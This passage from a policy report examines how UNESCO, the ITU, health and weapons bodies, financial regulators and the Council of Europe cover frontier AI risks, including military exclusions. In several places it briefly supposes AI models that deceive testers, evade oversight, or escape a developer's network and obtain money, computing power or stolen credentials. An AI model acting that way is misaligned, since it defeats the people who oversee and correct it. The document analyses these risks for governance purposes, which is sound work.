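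In the section on transparency, the team must consider whether the system can make decisions that the people in charge "lack expertise or competence to critique, modify or override". This is the question closest to loss of control, and it is an excellent one for a frontier model. A ministry answering honestly would probably say yes for some of the code the model writes. It would still learn little about whether the model might deliberately evade oversight, which only specialised tests could reveal.

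Even the right questions would often go unanswered, because the developer holds the information. UNESCO recognises this and suggests that buyers send parts of the form to bidders or write requirements into the contract. A large government could perhaps obtain unpublished test results that way, while a small one might receive only a link to the developer's website. Neither has to share the answers with UNESCO.

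The missing questions would be easy to add. The publication has a disclaimer that it does not commit UNESCO, so the staff could probably revise it without a vote by 193 governments. A question on whether others could adapt the system to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks would require every team that used the form to consider those risks.

### Defenders and critics

Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who oversaw the work, defended the organisation's approach well in her forewords to both tools. In the foreword to the UNESCO readiness method, she argued that the important decisions about AI are "not a technological discussion" because they concern the kind of world people want. Nearly every state has accepted the Recommendation, including many that have no seat at the OECD or the G7. In the foreword to the UNESCO impact assessment, she pointed out that companies had released generative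 AI before giving full assurances about its safety. She added that it could produce racist results, and people were already suffering such harms while experts debated future ones.

UNESCO also works on harms that richer institutions tend to overlook. Under the Recommendation, governments should study how translation programs and voice assistants affect endangered languages, and help poorer countries take part in AI governance. The Dutch scholar Dorine van Norren examined UNESCO's preparatory work through ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. She argued that a people's language carries its view of the world, so AI designed in one culture can entrench that culture's assumptions. Testing whether a model can write malicious code would not reveal this problem. The final text of the Recommendation describes every human as belonging "to a greater whole",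 which is some evidence that UNESCO can absorb ideas like ubuntu.

The critics' strongest argument is about what happens after states adopt principles. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt compared AI ethics with medical ethics, on which much of it is modelled. He found that AI development lacks four things that make principles effective in medicine: common aims and duties to the people it serves, a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Engineers may ignore UNESCO's principles because they have never heard of them, whereas doctors who ignore medical ethics can lose the right to practise.

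Mittelstadt wrote before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. UNESCO has since argued that the text's monitoring chapters and two tools set it apart from other international instruments. The tools respond to his third point by giving officials a method, but they do much less for accountability, because governments choose whether to use them, report on their own progress and face no sanction if they stop.

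UNESCO can organise technical tests of AI models when the danger falls within its ethical approach. *Challenging systematic prejudices* (2024), a study by UNESCO and IRCAI, a research centre in Slovenia, examined GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and found that one model described women in domestic roles about four times as often as men. In 2025 UNESCO also published a guide to "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The guide focuses on stereotypes and violence against women. UNESCO could do this work with models that anyone can use or download, whereas seriously testing whether a model can help make biological weapons requires specialists, secure facilities and often the developer's cooperation.

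In February 2024, eight organisations, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Lenovo, agreed with UNESCO to apply the Recommendation in their work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not part of the agreement, and it did not give UNESCO access to unreleased models.

### The American withdrawal and UNESCO's plans

In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO again. The State Department objected to the organisation's "divisive social and cultural causes", its emphasis on the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, because Article II of UNESCO's constitution sets the date at the end of the year after a member gives notice.

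The financial loss is serious but manageable. Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, put the American contribution at 8% of UNESCO's total budget and said the organisation had prepared for the decision. Work on AI ethics may lose proportionally less funding, because donors such as Japan have paid for some of it separately. But a cut to the regular budget makes it harder to hire the technical staff UNESCO would need for frontier AI.

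The withdrawal will probably reduce UNESCO's influence more than its budget. The Recommendation's chapters on gender equality, diversity and the environment helped win broad support among UNESCO's members, but the current American government dislikes these subjects. After December, UNESCO will have no member government with authority over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It could still approach the companies directly, and they may want its approval in countries where they hope to sell.

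Khaled El-Enany, an Egyptologist and former minister of tourism and antiquities, became Director-General in November 2025 after campaigning under the slogan "UNESCO for the People". Neither his career nor his slogan suggests that UNESCO will move towards testing frontier models, though this is weak evidence about what he will do. The member states' choices are more informative. At the session that elected him, four years after adopting the AI recommendation, they applied the method they knew from bioethics to another technology by adopting a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which covers devices that record or alter brain activity.

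## Bodies that meet AI through one sector

UNESCO and the OECD can at least discuss AI as a whole. Other bodies have a mandate for a single network, hazard or industry and deal with AI only where it enters that field. They employ or convene engineers, weapons inspectors and bank supervisors who know their own subjects very well, but each group sees a different part of the same frontier risk.

### Telecommunications: what the ITU is for

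Article 1 of the ITU's constitution begins with international cooperation for "the improvement and rational use of telecommunications of all kinds". The ITU should also help developing countries and spread the benefits of new telecommunication technologies. An annex defines telecommunication broadly, as sending or receiving signs, writing, images, sounds "or intelligence of any nature" (meaning information) by wire, radio or similar means.

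That definition counts every answer a chatbot sends to a user as telecommunication. It also covers every telephone call, yet the ITU is not generally thought to have authority over what people say on the telephone. The definition therefore gives the ITU a much stronger claim to authority over the connection between the user and the model than over what the model can do.

The ITU's Radio Regulations are a binding treaty on the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. States accept them because a transmitter in one country can interfere with signals in another. But the ITU's standards for networks and equipment, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. All of its AI standards are voluntary in this way.

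### The 2022 resolution on AI

The ITU's member states meet every four years at the Plenipotentiary Conference, its highest body. In Bucharest in 2022, they adopted their first resolution devoted to AI, Resolution 214, titled *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies*. In it, they asked the ITU to continue its work on "AI related to telecommunications/ICTs", and only "within its mandate and core competencies".

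The ITU's two main tasks under the resolution are to help build networks that can support AI, such as fast connections to data centres, and to promote AI that makes networks more efficient, such as software that predicts faults in mobile masts. The members acknowledged that AI brings "opportunities and challenges", but the resolution does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "security".

A government that wanted a wider role for the ITU could point to the term "ICTs", since AI is itself an information technology. The campaign group Global Partners Digital judged in *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* (2022) that the AI resolution would not affect the ITU's mandate, but might encourage attempts to extend the scope of its work, as had happened with internet-connected devices. The group also predicted that the conferences that steer the ITU's separate branches would pass their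 own AI resolutions, which they did in New Delhi in 2024 and Baku in 2025.

Global Partners Digital reported that members at the same 2022 conference rejected several proposals for the ITU to do more on cybersecurity, including through databases of software vulnerabilities. Such databases could be useful when AI models find flaws faster than people can repair them. The ITU's role in addressing AI-assisted cyberattacks is therefore limited partly by its members' choice, and they could have expanded that role without changing the ITU's constitution.

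### AI for Good and the ITU's standards

The ITU's best-known AI programme is AI for Good, which began in 2017 and has more than 50 UN partners. It looks for practical uses of AI in fields such as health, farming and disaster warning, and holds a yearly summit in Geneva. The July 2026 summit and a parallel ITU forum drew more than 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026).

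The programme is only part of a large portfolio. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts over 100 AI activities and over 470 AI standards and related publications, either finished or in progress. They cover subjects such as image compression, speech quality, the environmental impact of AI and 5G network management. Almost all of this work follows naturally from the 2022 resolution, but very little of it would help anyone judge whether a model is dangerous.

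The ITU's staff know about the larger risks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, has a chapter that covers safety standards and red-teaming, but the chapter mainly describes work by others, such as the International AI Safety Report and the European Union's AI Act. Academic advisers to the ITU are also preparing a report that will cover artificial general intelligence.

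In July 2026 the ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE among its more than 40 members. The American and Chinese governments are absent. Civil society and academia are too, which the signatories of an open letter complained about. The commission is meant to expand access to AI, build trust and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. It is modeled on a broadband commission that the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010.

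The commission gives the ITU regular contact with some of the companies that supply frontier AI, and a chief executive might well answer a call from a fellow member. But its members joined to spread AI, and nobody has asked them to disclose test results. An ITU official at the same summit considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

One ITU standard goes beyond networks to the model itself. In March 2025 the ITU adopted F.748.44, a standard for benchmarking foundation models. Stokel-Walker reports that its promoters billed it as the first international standard of this kind. Foundation models are broadly the same as general-purpose models, and a benchmark is a common set of tests for comparing them. The standard's number places it, oddly, in the ITU's series on "non-telephone telecommunication services". A state-backed Chinese research academy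 leads the effort to turn the standard into an international testing system.

F.748.44 is good evidence that members can broaden a narrow mandate when they want to. If they can agree on how to benchmark general-purpose models, they could in principle also agree on how to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks. They would still need developers to run the tests and publish the results. Western governments might also distrust a safety test for American models if Chinese institutions had led its development, however good it was.

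### Identity papers for AI agents

The ITU came closest to addressing loss of control in July 2026, when it announced a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, for example by choosing a supplier, agreeing a price and paying. According to Nairametrics, a Nigerian business news site, the group will work on ways to verify an agent's identity and judge whether it can be trusted. It also plans security benchmarks for checking agents continuously and aims to preserve meaningful human control over financial transactions and critical infrastructure.

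The ITU has a good record with this sort of problem. Its X.509 standard, from 1988, sets the format of the certificates that browsers use to check, for example, that a bank's website is genuine. Software companies adopted it voluntarily because a common format is useful to everyone, and a standard for agent identity might spread in the same way.

An identity system works best on agents whose owners want them to be recognised. An agent that had escaped its developer's control might use stolen credentials or look for services that do not require any. But if most banks and cloud companies refused agents without valid credentials, an escaped agent would find it harder to pay for computing power. The standard would therefore help people contain a limited loss of control, but it would do nothing to prevent one inside the developer's own network, where the agent already has permission to work.

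The focus group planned to meet first in Paris in November 2026 and then in Geneva in January 2027. It reports to the ITU's study group on security, which would have to turn the focus group's proposals into standards.

### The Doha conference of November 2026

The next Plenipotentiary Conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, received six proposals from governments to amend Resolution 214. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski described five of them as modest. These came from the African group, the Arab group, a European group, Australia, and China jointly with India and Viet Nam.

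The sixth came from the United States, which had helped propose the original resolution in 2022. According to the summary of Rutkowski's article, the American text would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and barred the ITU from supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. President Trump had adopted the new name and rejected international supervision of AI at the UN General Assembly in September, as AFP reported in *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

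The ITU helps run the secretariat of the UN's new AI panel and dialogue, and the dialogue has "AI governance" in its name. A strict reader of the prohibition could have argued that the ITU had to withdraw from the dialogue, and perhaps also stop its own work on human control of AI agents.

European governments also wanted a limited ITU, though for other reasons. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (June 2026) supported the ITU's work on trustworthy AI "within its mandate" and opposed duplication of other bodies' work. The ITU's staff had asked for more money for AI, but the document called for no increase in the unit used to calculate members' contributions.

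Much of this caution comes from an older dispute about the internet. In 2012 an attempt to revise the ITU's international telecommunications treaty split the membership, and fewer than half signed the result. The argument continued before the ITU's meeting in Doha, when CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* identified the central issue as how far the organisation's responsibilities should extend. A government that fears ITU control of the internet has a reason to resist a broad reading of "ICTs" in any resolution, including one on AI.

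The conference ended with 158 signatures from the 179 member states that attended. According to the ITU's summary, published by IT-Online (2026), the AI priority is to promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies". The members also supported AI standards for more efficient and resilient networks, and training for developing countries. The word "secure" is a small advance on the 2022 resolution, but the work is still mostly about networks.

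The ITU's summary uses "AI" throughout, which suggests that the American name did not prevail. The summary does not show what happened to the proposed ban on governance work. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November, but CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported that only authorised users could open them. The exact wording matters because the next conference is four years away.

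### Biological and chemical weapons: three bodies and one model

The WHO has written more about general-purpose models than most sector bodies. It published guidance on the ethics of AI for health in 2021 and on its regulation in 2023. In January 2024 it added guidance on large multi-modal models, with more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and health services. These models can work with several kinds of data, such as text and images. The WHO suggested, for instance, that governments assign an agency to assess and approve models for use in health care, and require independent audits after a large-scale release.

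Under a rule that covers only AI "for use in health care", the agency would examine whether a model gives a doctor incorrect dosing information or serves some patients worse than others. A developer that never offered its model to hospitals might not have to deal with the agency, even if the public could ask the same model about dangerous pathogens.

Other WHO staff work on the misuse of biology. The organization's 2022 framework covers the responsible use of the life sciences, and its 2024 guidance on laboratory biosecurity lists AI among the new technologies that bring risks. The WHO could bring these staff together with its experts on medical AI without new legal powers. Its guidance would still be voluntary, and it probably could not make binding rules for AI models without a treaty.

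The OPCW oversees a binding ban on chemical weapons and has inspectors to check compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount consistent with that purpose. The ban would therefore already cover a new poison designed by an AI model. The inspectors visit plants and storage sites that governments have declared, but governments do not have to declare AI companies, so inspectors have no routine reason to visit one.

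The treaty's rules on assistance might be stretched to cover companies that sell AI models. States must never assist anyone "in any way" to do what the Convention prohibits, and they must apply the same prohibition to people and companies on their territory. A company that knowingly sold a model for making chemical weapons would surely breach the national laws implementing this prohibition. The argument is much weaker against a company that sells a general-purpose model, adds safeguards and does not want anyone to misuse it. Prosecution would also usually come after the harm had occurred.

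The OPCW regularly learns about new technology through its Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts. The organisation held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, and a temporary working group on AI began work under the board in 2025. The advisers are interested in how AI might help someone make chemical weapons and how it might help inspectors. They can warn governments about a new capability, but only the member states can widen what the treaty requires countries to declare.

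The Biological Weapons Convention has an equally broad ban but almost no institution to support it. It covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so the ban still applies when someone uses AI to make a pathogen. But the Convention has no inspectors or standing verification body. A unit of a few officials in Geneva organises meetings and collects the information that states choose to send. The United States ended negotiations on an inspection system in 2001. In 2022 the members set up another working group on compliance and verification, which can agree only by consensus.

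President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might help catch states that cheat, but it would not make anyone responsible for testing what commercial models tell ordinary customers.

The mandates of these bodies overlap substantially. Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, fall under both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and any outbreak also concerns the WHO. But if a developer's tests showed that a new model could help a novice make a toxin weapon, neither convention would clearly require the company to tell anyone, and nor would the WHO's International Health Regulations.

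### Why financial bodies treated cyber capabilities as urgent

In 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and central banks treated AI models with strong cyber capabilities, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as an urgent matter for financial stability, although none of these institutions has a mandate for AI.

G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the global financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors. Its charter imposes no legal obligations, so it is not an international organisation in the strict sense. Its first task is to "assess vulnerabilities affecting the global financial system". That can cover vulnerabilities from any cause, including bad mortgages, a failing clearing house or a flaw in software that many banks use.

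The IMF, established by a 1944 treaty, reviews its members' economies and financial systems. In April 2024 its staff found that nearly a fifth of reported cyber incidents affected financial firms. Most direct losses were small, but the size of extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. That November the FSB warned that AI could increase cyber risk and make financial firms dependent on a few suppliers. IMF and FSB officials therefore had a suitable description of the problem before Mythos Preview existed.

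A healthy bank can fail within days if its customers believe they cannot get their money. If attackers froze payments at one large bank, customers elsewhere might withdraw their savings because they could not tell whether their own bank had the same flaw. Many banks share suppliers and rely on old software that is slow to repair, and an AI model that finds flaws quickly leaves them less time to repair it before an attack.

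A central banker can accept this argument without holding any opinion on AGI or on whether machines could pursue goals of their own. They need only believe that an attacker might get hold of the model or one like it. Financial supervisors are also used to planning for events that have not happened, so the lack of a past AI disaster is less of an obstacle to them. They run stress tests to see whether banks would survive a very severe recession, and some central banks have specialists attack banks' live computer systems with the banks' consent.

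National financial supervisors can act quickly because they can already tell a bank to repair its software, practise its recovery plan or report an attack. The Financial Stability Board cannot give such orders, but it can help supervisors respond in similar ways. In 2025 it published a common format for reporting incidents. A severe pandemic would also endanger the financial system, as the market panic of March 2020 showed, but a bank supervisor can do very little about a pathogen. A financial stability mandate is therefore most useful against frontier risks when the harm arrives through systems that supervisors already control.

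The authority of financial bodies mostly does not extend beyond banks to AI developers. Under its Articles of Agreement, the IMF can require economic information from members, but they need not provide detail that would disclose the affairs of individuals or corporations, so the American government would not have to give the IMF a developer's test results. Most financial supervisors cannot demand those results from the developer either.

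Since January 2025, European financial authorities have had powers to oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical to finance, and the United Kingdom has a similar system. An AI developer could come under these rules if enough banks depended on its model. But the rules are meant to protect banks if their suppliers fail, and a model can help an attacker even if no bank has bought it.

### Expertise without a duty to look

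| Field | What the mandate is about | Strongest means of action | What no one at the body has to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications (ITU) | Networks and communication | A treaty on radio; voluntary standards for AI | Whether a model is dangerous |
| Health (WHO) | People's health | Binding rules on a few subjects; guidance on AI | Models that nobody sells for health care |
| Chemical weapons (OPCW) | Toxic chemicals and their purpose | Binding ban and inspections | A developer's tests for chemical misuse |
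| Biological weapons (Convention) | Pathogens, toxins and their purpose | Binding ban without inspections | A developer's tests for biological misuse |
| Finance (FSB, IMF, central banks) | The stability of the system | National supervisors' orders to banks | Models as a danger to anyone outside finance |

Sector bodies usually have practical advantages that general AI bodies lack. An OPCW inspector knows what a suspicious chemical plant looks like, and a central bank already knows the people who run the payment system. A broad AI institute would need years to build such contacts. But no sector body has a duty to examine a frontier model as a whole, and the same model may concern all of them at once.

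### Can each sector stop the harm at its own door?

An AI model's output usually has to pass through a laboratory, a payment system or a power station before it can do damage, and specialists there may be able to stop it. If so, governments could strengthen those sectors and leave the models alone.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal a password, so they argued that the main defences should be elsewhere, for instance in software that scans incoming mail. Sector defences also work against attackers who don't use AI, and they still work when someone downloads an open-weight model without safeguards.

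The argument is quite good for biological and chemical weapons, because an attacker with a model's advice still has to overcome several other obstacles, such as getting the materials. As an illustration, if three independent obstacles each stopped half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight would succeed. Checks on the sale of dangerous materials could therefore save many lives even if every model freely gave harmful advice, though a single successful attack could still be a catastrophe.

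Cyberattacks often work the other way round, because an attacker can choose the weakest of many targets. If an attacker tried ten organisations and each had an independent 90% chance of holding out, the chance that all ten would hold out is about 35%. Their chances are not actually independent, because one flaw in shared software can expose all of them at once. Large banks have strict supervisors and money for repairs, but a small hospital or a town's waterworks may have neither. The urgent response in finance could push some attackers towards these easier targets.

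Relying on sectors alone also duplicates work, because thousands of organisations have to prepare separately for the same new AI capability. A developer's safeguard protects every sector from people who would misuse its model, although skilled users may get round it. The two approaches work best together, since developers can delay the spread of a capability while the sectors repair their defences.

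Loss of control is the hardest case for the reply. It could begin inside the developer's own network, which no sector body supervises for this purpose. An escaped system would still need electricity, computing power and probably money, so banks could freeze its accounts and network operators could cut its connections. Under Article 35 of the ITU's constitution, a state may suspend international telecommunication services if it immediately informs the other members through the Secretary-General. That power might help in an emergency, but the government would first have to know where the system was running. The ITU would only pass on the notice.

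Even well-prepared sectors may fail to recognise a danger spread across several of them. A bank might notice an unusual payment, a laboratory supplier an odd order and a cloud company a sudden demand for computing power. Each event could have an innocent explanation, and none of these organisations has a duty to combine the reports. They would all benefit from hearing early about a worrying test result, but currently a developer would have to warn each one separately and decide how much to tell it.

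## The exclusion of military and national security matters

Governments often exclude military matters, and sometimes national security, when they give an international body a mandate to work on AI. The Council of Europe has had an exclusion of this kind since 1949, and the UN General Assembly wrote one into the mandate of its two new AI bodies in 2025. Such exclusions are hard to apply to frontier models because a hospital, an intelligence service and an army can all buy access to the same model.

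### A UN limit that grew stricter in drafting

UN General Assembly Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), sets the terms for the two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to its preamble, the activities of both are "limited to the non-military domain" and exclude any AI meant for the armed forces.

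Diplomats reached this wording in stages. In the United Nations' second draft (2025), "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments had decided to create the two bodies. In the third draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The panel could have argued that this limit applied only to the resolution and that its own reports could mention military uses. The fourth draft, dated 17 July 2025, ruled out that argument by extending the limit to everything the panel and the dialogue do.

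The panel has only the tasks the Assembly gave it, and the Assembly said explicitly what it did not want the panel to do. A panel member could still argue that the limit is only guidance, because it appears in the preamble and preambles usually explain a text without creating duties, but this argument is weak.

The resolution does not define "military" or mention national security. Many intelligence services are civilian agencies, so the wording does not clearly bar the panel from discussing how they use AI.

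### Security and defence in the Council of Europe's treaty

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of the European Union, 2024) has separate rules for national security and national defence. Under Article 3(2), a state does not have to apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

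Under the security rule, a government may choose to apply the convention to its intelligence service, for example by documenting the AI systems the service uses and letting people complain about them. It could adopt the same rules for its army under national law, but those rules would fall outside the convention.

The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) shows that the drafters took the defence wording from the organisation's founding Statute, which excludes national defence from its work. The report also narrows the national security exemption, which covers companies as well as state agencies, but only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. The convention still applies to dual-use systems intended for other purposes, and to ordinary police work where national security is not at stake.

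Critics objected to the security rule before and after governments adopted it. ECNL (2023), a European group that works on the law affecting civil society, argued that a separate exception for AI was unnecessary because human rights treaties already let governments restrict some rights for national security, provided the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) called the adopted rule a "blanket exemption".

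An intelligence service that used AI to spy on journalists without any legal basis would still violate human rights law. But the convention would not require its government to assess the system's risks, test it before use or report on it, and these are the duties most likely to reveal a problem early.

Article 3(3) does not concern military or national security matters, but it may affect frontier AI even more than the exclusion for national security. It exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could rely on this exemption while training a model with dangerous biological knowledge. Its case would be weaker once its own engineers used the model every day, since it would arguably have made the model available to them. The OECD and UNESCO texts have no such exemption,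 but they are voluntary.

The exemption leaves one useful duty in place. Under Article 25(2), governments must exchange relevant information "as appropriate" about serious AI risks, including those that have arisen in research or the private sector. One government could therefore warn another about a worrying laboratory result, if it knew of the result and did not consider it a national security secret.

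### A treaty not yet in force

So far, only the European Union has agreed to be bound by the convention, which has not yet taken effect. Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. On 23 October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but no other ratification. China had not signed.

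The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU is not a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three. No EU country has signed in its own name, and unless that changes, the three will have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

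The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" in an analysis that Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, drew on. It is a binding treaty in form, but for now it mostly lets governments express support for human rights in AI. A government can improve its reputation just by signing, while ratification may require new laws and a vote in parliament. Once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties would begin to interpret the text and review what each country does.

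Even then, governments would have considerable freedom in how they deal with AI companies, though each must state how it will address risks from private actors. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, such measures may be voluntary. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected the exemptions for national security and for most private activity to limit the convention's effect.

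### Why governments wanted the limits

The Council of Europe's exclusion of defence predates AI as a field of research. Ten states founded the organisation in May 1949, a month after the North Atlantic Treaty created NATO as a separate military alliance. Sweden and Ireland joined the Council but not NATO. A human rights organisation that also handled defence would have duplicated NATO's work and made membership awkward for neutral countries. Stoyanova argues more generally in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the setting in which governments negotiated the convention affected its scope.

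The UN had no comparable rule, since peace and disarmament are among its main tasks. The drafts do not show which governments asked for the stricter wording, but several motives are plausible. Armies do not want foreign experts to describe what their systems can do. A government may also fear that a scientific panel's finding about a weapon will be used to argue for banning it. Others may have wanted to protect the talks on military AI already under way elsewhere.

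The limit probably also made agreement easier. The UN General Assembly's library record shows that the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. Governments with large military AI programmes might have asked for a vote if the panel could have studied those programmes. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts*, the UN summary of that day's meeting, describes the purpose of the two bodies as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides. Delegates who had negotiated a text about development had little reason to risk their remaining goodwill by raising the subject of weapons.

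### Where governments discuss military AI

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". An example would be a drone that recognises a tank and attacks it without further instructions.

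Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reported that a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The experts' report lists elements for a possible international instrument but doesn't settle whether the instrument should be binding. The convention's 128 member states then met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report.

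Members of a UN weapons convention negotiated through the last night of talks on autonomous weapons but did not agree to begin work on a binding treaty. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but Russia obstructed the talks and the United States opposed binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reports by the Guardian and the Associated Press. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block an agreement.

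The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted by the end of 2026, was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

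The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, can decide by majority. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution there in favour of negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. Such a resolution shows how isolated the opponents are but cannot bind them. The committee's work extends beyond autonomous weapons. In December 2024, governments affirmed in the *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI.

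The Security Council has also discussed the subject. The head of the Red Cross argued in a statement to the Council on 24 November that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, Spoljaric, 2026).

These military talks overlap only partly with frontier AI risks. An autonomous weapon can run on a small program that only recognises vehicles, and a frontier model that writes malicious code for an army does not select targets in the sense the Geneva experts mean. Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026) reported that the Red Cross does see a connection, warning that AI's growing ability to operate outside the control of developers, testers and users makes rules on weapons more urgent. But a weapons treaty would still not cover a model that escaped from a civilian laboratory.

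### A civilian model that can attack computers

Suppose a company sells a model that repairs software, and tests show that it can also break into well-defended networks. The UN panel's mandate would allow it to summarise research on how quickly such models find flaws, how criminals use them against hospitals and how well the developer's safeguards work. The panel could not address an army's plans for the same model.

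A report that leaves out states' armed forces describes only part of the danger, because states are among the most capable attackers. An institution can still give useful advice without discussing who the attackers are. For example, the financial authorities that responded to cyber-capable models in 2026 told banks to repair their systems, which makes those systems safer against both criminals and armed forces.

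The Council of Europe's convention would also cover civilian use of this model, because its developer intends it for ordinary customers. If an army bought access, the army's use would fall outside the convention, but sales to everyone else would still be covered. A government that declared the whole model a national security matter because of one military contract would be applying the exclusion much more broadly than the explanatory report supports.

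The larger loss is probably access to information. Some of the best tests for weapons-related abilities depend on classified knowledge, such as how a real weapon works. A government that has the results can keep them secret on security grounds, even when the model is on sale to the public. The panel would then have full authority to discuss the model's dangers but lack the most important evidence about them.

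### A government agency that uses a commercial model

The user's purpose matters more in this case because several parts of one government may use the same commercial model. The table shows how the convention, once in force, would treat these uses, and whether the UN bodies could discuss them.

| User and purpose | Council of Europe convention | UN panel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| A tax office checks returns | Applies | May discuss it |
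| A contractor decides welfare claims for a ministry | Applies | May discuss it |
| Police investigate a fraud | Applies, unless national security is at stake | May discuss it |
| A civilian intelligence service searches intercepted messages | The government may choose not to apply it, but human rights law still binds it | Unclear |
| An army selects targets | Does not apply | May not discuss it |

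Read literally, resolution 79/325 would allow the panel to examine an intelligence service's use of AI, as long as the service is not working for the armed forces. In practice, a government could easily object that the service also provides intelligence to the armed forces, and the panel has no way to settle the dispute.

The exclusions do less harm if the danger comes from the model itself. A model that ignores instructions or deceives its testers may do so in a tax office as well as in an army. An international body could study the fault in civilian use and publish its findings, which military users could then read. Military users might have found the same fault earlier, but they would have had no duty to warn anyone.

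### A state that steals model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and could also retrain it to remove its safeguards. A foreign intelligence service would therefore have a strong reason to steal the weights of a leading model, and the developer might not notice the theft for months.

No international body discussed here has a clear mandate to decide whether such a theft was lawful. The government responsible would deny the theft or treat it as a national security matter. The UN panel works from existing research and has no investigators, so it could not identify the thief. It might not know whether the exclusion applied, since that could depend on whether the thief wanted the model for an army or for a state-owned company.

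In 1996, the International Court of Justice distinguished between a weapon's effects and the legality of its use. That distinction is useful here because several bodies could deal with the conditions that made the theft possible, and with what may follow, even if none of them may judge the theft itself. The panel could report how well developers protect their weights. Article 12 of the Council of Europe's convention requires governments to take appropriate measures to promote reliable AI, and these could include security requirements "throughout the lifecycle". The OECD already asks companies in its Hiroshima questionnaire how they protect their models. All of this could happen before a theft, when it would be most useful.

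### The UN's scientific panel

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommended them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. The members include Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

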